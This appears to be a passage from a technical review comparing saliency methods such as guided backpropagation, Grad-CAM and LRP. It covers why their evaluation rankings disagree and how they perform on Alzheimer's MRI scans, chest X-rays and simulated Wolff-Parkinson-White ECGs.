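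Guided backpropagation did no better than the random order, and neither did the gradient or integrated gradients. Guided maps may still mark useful pixels, because, as Rao and colleagues point out, a removed patch can still influence a network through its shape and position. This especially affects guided maps, which consist largely of contours. If a bird's outline is painted grey, the grey line still has the shape of a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it, whereas random removal leaves no such shape. Arras and colleagues object more generally that the retrained network is not the one whose decisions the map was meant to explain.

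The test does count against the stronger claim that all the evidence lies in the bright pixels of a guided map. Enough information about the class remains elsewhere, or in the holes, for a new network to find it.

### Why the rankings disagree

Grad-CAM scores best of the four methods in the table on PASCAL and worst on CLEVR-XAI when the target is a single object. Guided backpropagation does almost the reverse. Some of this difference comes from choices that have little to do with the backward rule.

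A method's score depends heavily on the layer where it is computed. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, which is an easier task than continuing to the pixels. When Rebuffi and colleagues let each method use its best layer, the gradient's score on VGG-16 rose from 76.3% to 86.6%, matching Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50 the gradient scored higher than guided backpropagation, whose score on the difficult images rose from 59.4% to 67.9% at the third of the network's four stages. On VGG-16 guided backpropagation gained nothing because its best layer was the input itself. Their table lists this exception, although their text says the input was never the best layer. The best-layer scores are slightly too high because each layer was chosen for scoring highest on the test.

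Computing maps at a higher layer does not always improve localisation. In most of the networks that Rao and colleagues tested, including ResNet-50, every position of the last convolutional layer receives the same backward signal. The gradient and guided maps at that layer are therefore uniform and always score 25% on the grid. Grad-CAM avoids this by multiplying the signal by the activations, but on ResNet-50 it scored below the image-centre baseline at most layers other than the last.

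The treatment of signs and colour channels can change the score as much as the choice of method. Rebuffi and colleagues made maps from the same derivatives in two ways, by taking the largest absolute value across the channels and by summing the signed values. On PASCAL with VGG-16, the largest absolute value scored 86.6% at its best layer and the signed sum scored 76.8% at its best layer. However, the signed sum was the version that gave clearly different maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes.

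Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best one for each method. For the mass measure, the best one usually squared the values, which favours concentrated maps. If each of a target's 10 pixels has the value 3 and the other 90 pixels have the value 1, the target holds 25% of the mass before squaring and 50% after. Squaring doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so the second measure is a fairer basis for comparing guided backpropagation with the gradient. Guided backpropagation has a larger lead on that measure, 53% to 34%.

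Rao and colleagues found that smoothing could also reverse a ranking. They blurred maps made with integrated gradients and with the gradient multiplied by the input. On VGG-19, integrated gradients at the pixels then beat Grad-CAM at the last layer, but with a blur 257 pixels wide on a grid only 448 pixels wide. Blurring improves the score because nearby positive and negative values cancel. Suppose neighbouring pixels have the values 5 and −3 on the correct tile and 3 and −5 on a wrong one. If only positive values count, the correct tile has 5/8 of the attribution. Averaging each pair gives 1 and −1, so the correct tile has all of it.

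They did not blur guided maps, and the gain would probably be smaller, because blurring relies on the negative evidence that guided backpropagation removes. If a backward ReLU had already set the two negative values to zero, the averages would be 2.5 and 1.5, and the right tile's share would still be 5/8. Blurring also failed to help the gradient multiplied by the input in networks with batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the recentring, which makes the sign of each contribution close to arbitrary.

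The remaining difference comes from what the user asks the network to explain. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the class determines which channels count, and Grad-CAM's weights capture this. In a CLEVR scene, the question determines which position counts after the last convolutional layer, and Grad-CAM loses this information by averaging over positions. Its grid is also coarse there, because four layers with a stride of 2 leave 7 × 7 cells of about 330 pixels each, while a small target averages 189 pixels.

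Guided backpropagation has the opposite strengths. It localises well when the input singles out one object, either through a question or because the photograph contains only one object. It loses most of that advantage when only the chosen class indicates which object to localise.

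## Medical images and signals

Researchers often treat a medical scan as an image with one object of interest and ask a single question about it. The map should show a doctor the evidence for the network's answer. Several studies have tried this on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks parts of the brain, especially the hippocampus and other areas of the temporal lobe.

### Patients and healthy controls

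In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) compared guided backpropagation with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on 969 MRI scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy controls. They warped every scan onto a standard brain, so that a given position corresponds to the same region in everyone. They trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to distinguish patients from controls. It correctly classified 87.96% of the test scans, which came from 30 patients and 30 controls who were not in the training set.

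In one study, researchers drew LRP maps for the "Alzheimer's" output on every test scan, including those of healthy people. On average, these maps were much brighter for patients than for controls. The guided backpropagation maps were bright for both groups, and in several regions, including the white matter and the cerebellum, their total was higher for controls. The guided maps were brightest for scans the network had misclassified.

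Böhle and colleagues concluded that LRP shows the evidence for Alzheimer's disease in a particular person, while guided backpropagation shows where the network is sensitive to change, regardless of the diagnosis. A later review, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, repeats this as a finding that LRP maps are more "class-discriminative".

### How the class score sets the brightness

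The difference in brightness is weak evidence for that claim. An LRP map adds up to the score it explains, so the map for a patient with an Alzheimer's score of 0.9 would be nine times as bright as the map for a control with a score of 0.1, even if both maps had exactly the same pattern.

The guided maps may have had the opposite bias. In an earlier comparison, Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, started the guided pass from the output probability. If Böhle and colleagues did the same, the signal that enters the last hidden layer is

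$$p(1-p)\,(w_{\text{AD}} - w_{\text{HC}})$$

where $p$ is the probability of Alzheimer's disease and the two vectors hold the weights into the logits for "Alzheimer's" and "healthy control". Multiplying this signal by a positive number multiplies the whole guided map by the same number, because the rule blocks signals according to their sign and not their size. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.0475 when $p = 0.95$, so an undecided network gives a map about five times as bright. This would explain why the misclassified scans had the brightest maps. Böhle and colleagues themselves suggest that the network was "unsure" about these scans.

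The main results of Böhle and colleagues also use LRP with the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues later found that this rule loses nearly all information about the class on image networks, including one with the same number of layers as Böhle's. If this also happens in Böhle's network, the LRP map for "healthy" on a patient's scan would have nearly the same pattern as the map for "Alzheimer's", but dimmer. Böhle and colleagues did not compare the maps for the two outputs on the same scan.

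Part of the comparison still holds. The ratio of patients' to controls' LRP values was highest in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, whereas it would be the same in every region if only the total score mattered. LRP maps also differed between individuals. The two most dissimilar maps among the confident cases came from patients whom the network scored above 0.9. One map was concentrated in the temporal lobe, and the other had more relevance in frontal areas. The patients' scores were too close to explain this difference. LRP therefore seems to reflect differences between individual brains, but a method can do this without separating the classes.

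Among correctly classified patients, the LRP total in the hippocampus had a correlation of −0.560 with hippocampal volume, so smaller hippocampi tended to be brighter in the LRP maps. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.096, which was not significant. Overall map brightness could also explain part of this difference. If a small hippocampus raises the Alzheimer's score, it makes the whole LRP map brighter and, under the formula above, the whole guided backpropagation map dimmer. Dividing each map by its own total before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

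### Maps from retrained networks

Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, tested whether retraining a network changes its maps. They trained a similar network ten times with identical settings but different random starting weights. Balanced accuracy, which gives patients and controls equal weight, ranged from 83.06% to 90.12%. The average guided maps differed visibly between runs. Only some highlighted the hippocampus, but almost all marked the edges of the brain.

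Eitel and Ritter then ranked the brain regions for each network by total attribution, by attribution per unit of volume, and by the ratio of attribution in patients to attribution in controls. For each ranking, they measured how far the networks' top ten regions agreed.

| Method | Total | Per unit of volume | Patients ÷ controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
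| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

The near-perfect agreement on totals arises partly because large regions, such as the white matter, collect the most attribution. A completely flat map would score 100%. Guided backpropagation drops to 68.6% on the ratio of patients to controls, the measure most relevant to the diagnosis.

A stable map need not be specific to a class. An edge detector, for example, would give identical maps for all ten networks and both diagnoses. Guided maps change little when the upper layers get random weights, and the same insensitivity would help keep them stable across retraining. Eitel and Ritter strongly prefer methods whose maps agree across training runs. That makes sense if the map is meant to reveal something about the disease, but if the ten networks learned to rely on different regions, a faithful map should differ between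 them.

### Two classes and a shared anatomy

Aligning the scans makes maps much easier to analyse. Researchers can average the maps over many people, add up the values in named regions and compare patients with controls. With only two classes, they also don't have to choose which rival class to compare against.

Class insensitivity is also hard to detect in Alzheimer's scans because the evidence for both answers is in the same place, unlike a cat and a dog in a photograph, which occupy different pixels. A shrunken hippocampus counts towards "Alzheimer's" and a full-sized one towards "healthy", so correct maps for both outputs should mark the hippocampus. The maps should differ in sign, depending on whether the hippocampus counts for or against the diagnosis. But both Alzheimer's comparisons of guided backpropagation with other methods, by Rieke and Böhle, used absolute values for the guided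 maps, which removes the sign.

Aligned anatomy also makes it easy for a map to look medically sensible, because a method that outlines prominent structures will mark some clinically important ones in every patient. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a study of brain tumour grading in which Grad-CAM and guided maps marked both the tumour and the nearby ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. The review notes that the ventricles can indicate malignancy too. That may be true, but a map can hardly fail a test of plausibility if marks both on and off the tumour count as reasonable. In some cases the guided maps also contained spurious patterns.

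The network may even use evidence from outside the brain. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, found this in a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, using scans of 128 patients and 290 controls. Summing a map only within the regions of a brain atlas would miss such evidence. A region that is dark on the map may still be diseased. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that a classifier may need only part of the temporal lobe for its diagnosis and ignore other regions that the disease has damaged.

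### Chest X-rays with marked abnormalities

Chest X-rays with marked abnormalities allow a more direct test of location. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public collections. One has outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and the other has boxes around areas of pneumonia. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each disease. The test sets included 246 X-rays with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia.

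As a simple baseline, they averaged all the outlines or boxes from the training and validation images and used the result as the map for every patient. As a stronger comparison, they trained a U-Net to outline pneumothorax and a RetinaNet to draw boxes around pneumonia. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random pixel inside the marked area scores higher than a random pixel outside it. Random scoring would give 0.5.

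| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.687 | 0.763 |
| Same average mask for everyone | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.874 | 0.947 |

Arun and colleagues' main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits small targets better because it does not give a method credit for the many easy background pixels. On that measure, the average mask, which ignores the patient's X-ray, beat both guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM for pneumonia and did not differ significantly from either for pneumothorax. The trained localisers were significantly better than all eight methods, though they had the advantage of learning from marked examples.

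Guided backpropagation maps from the trained pneumonia classifier were also no better at finding pneumonia than maps from a random network, though training did help for pneumothorax. Training improved Guided Grad-CAM for both diseases, presumably because of its Grad-CAM mask.

As in other localisation tests, a correct map can still score badly if the classifier uses something outside the marked area. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax.

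### A pass on the last step

Arun and colleagues also ran the cascading randomisation test. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps before and after randomisation was lower than the average similarity between the trained network's maps of two different X-rays.

| Method | Pneumothorax: fully random | Pneumothorax: threshold | Pneumonia: fully random | Pneumonia: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
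| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

Guided backpropagation passed on both collections, but only when the randomisation reached the bottom layer, and on pneumothorax it passed by just 0.004. At every earlier step, its map still resembled the original more than maps of two different patients resemble each other. This agrees with the earlier tests, in which guided maps hardly depended on the later layers.

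The researchers then compared maps from two separately trained copies of Inception v3, and maps from Inception v3 with those from a different network design, DenseNet-121, setting a minimum SSIM of 0.5 for both comparisons. Between the two copies, Guided Grad-CAM reached the minimum for both diseases and guided backpropagation for pneumonia only. Between the two designs, Guided Grad-CAM reached it for pneumonia only and guided backpropagation for neither disease. Two independently trained U-Nets had an average SSIM of 0.976, but their outputs are probably blank over most of the image, which raises the score.

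None of these tests compares two classes on the same X-ray. One could train a single network on both diseases and test it on X-rays with pneumonia in one lung and pneumothorax on the other side. If the guided map for each disease marked both sides equally, the maps would clearly be insensitive to class.

Clinicians' ratings may not reveal the problem. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM mask, so it would inherit errors in the mask. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core.

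### Electrocardiograms with 24 classes

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) record the heart's electrical activity as several voltage traces, called leads. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues, 2025) applies guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM to a network that classifies ECGs. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers of the heart bypasses the normal route. Doctors can destroy this connection with a catheter, but they need to locate it first.

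Ragonesi and colleagues used 8,842 simulated 12-lead ECGs, all from a computer model of one healthy person's heart. The network had to place the connection in one of 24 regions of the heart. They arranged each signal as an image with a row for each of 200 time steps and a column for each lead. The network they explained classified 95.03% of the test signals correctly. It never shrinks its input, so Grad-CAM gives a separate value for each time step and lead, which makes the mask in Guided Grad-CAM much finer than on a photograph.

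Grad-CAM marked broad stretches across many leads, while guided backpropagation picked out particular leads at similar times. Ragonesi and colleagues judged Guided Grad-CAM the most precise. They checked the maps in two ways:

- The expert who had generated the data compared the maps with the spread of voltage through the simulated heart. The maps highlighted the QRS complex, the large deflection as the lower chambers activate, and the delta wave, a slurred start to it that is typical of the syndrome.
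- They added up the absolute Guided Grad-CAM values for each lead. Lead V2 came first, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL, and lead I came last. An earlier study of the same simulated ECGs had also found V2 the most sensitive to the connection's location.

Neither check could reveal class insensitivity. The researchers explained only correctly classified signals, and only for the correct region. The QRS complex matters for all 24 regions, so maps that marked it regardless of class would still look physiologically sound. The researchers also grouped the signals by shape before interpreting the maps, so a method that merely copied the waveform would still give consistent maps within each group.

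The agreement on V2 has a similar problem. The earlier study found that the waveform itself varies most in V2, so a map that partly reproduces the signal might favour V2 without showing what the network uses. Ragonesi and colleagues caution that the position of this one heart and its electrodes may also have contributed.

The layout of the input could also have affected the ranking. In the usual order of leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL, aVF, then V1 to V6), the four top-ranked leads are the four middle columns and lead I is at the edge. If the input used that order, lead I had fewer paths into the network because fewer filter positions cover an edge column. Retraining with the leads in a different order would test this.

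With 24 classes, one can test class sensitivity directly by comparing the maps for two distant regions on the same ECG. The 44 test signals that the network misclassified would provide a harder test. In 39 of them, the correct region ranked second. For these signals, one could compare the maps for the predicted and correct regions, then flatten the parts of the signal where the maps differ to see whether those parts caused the error.
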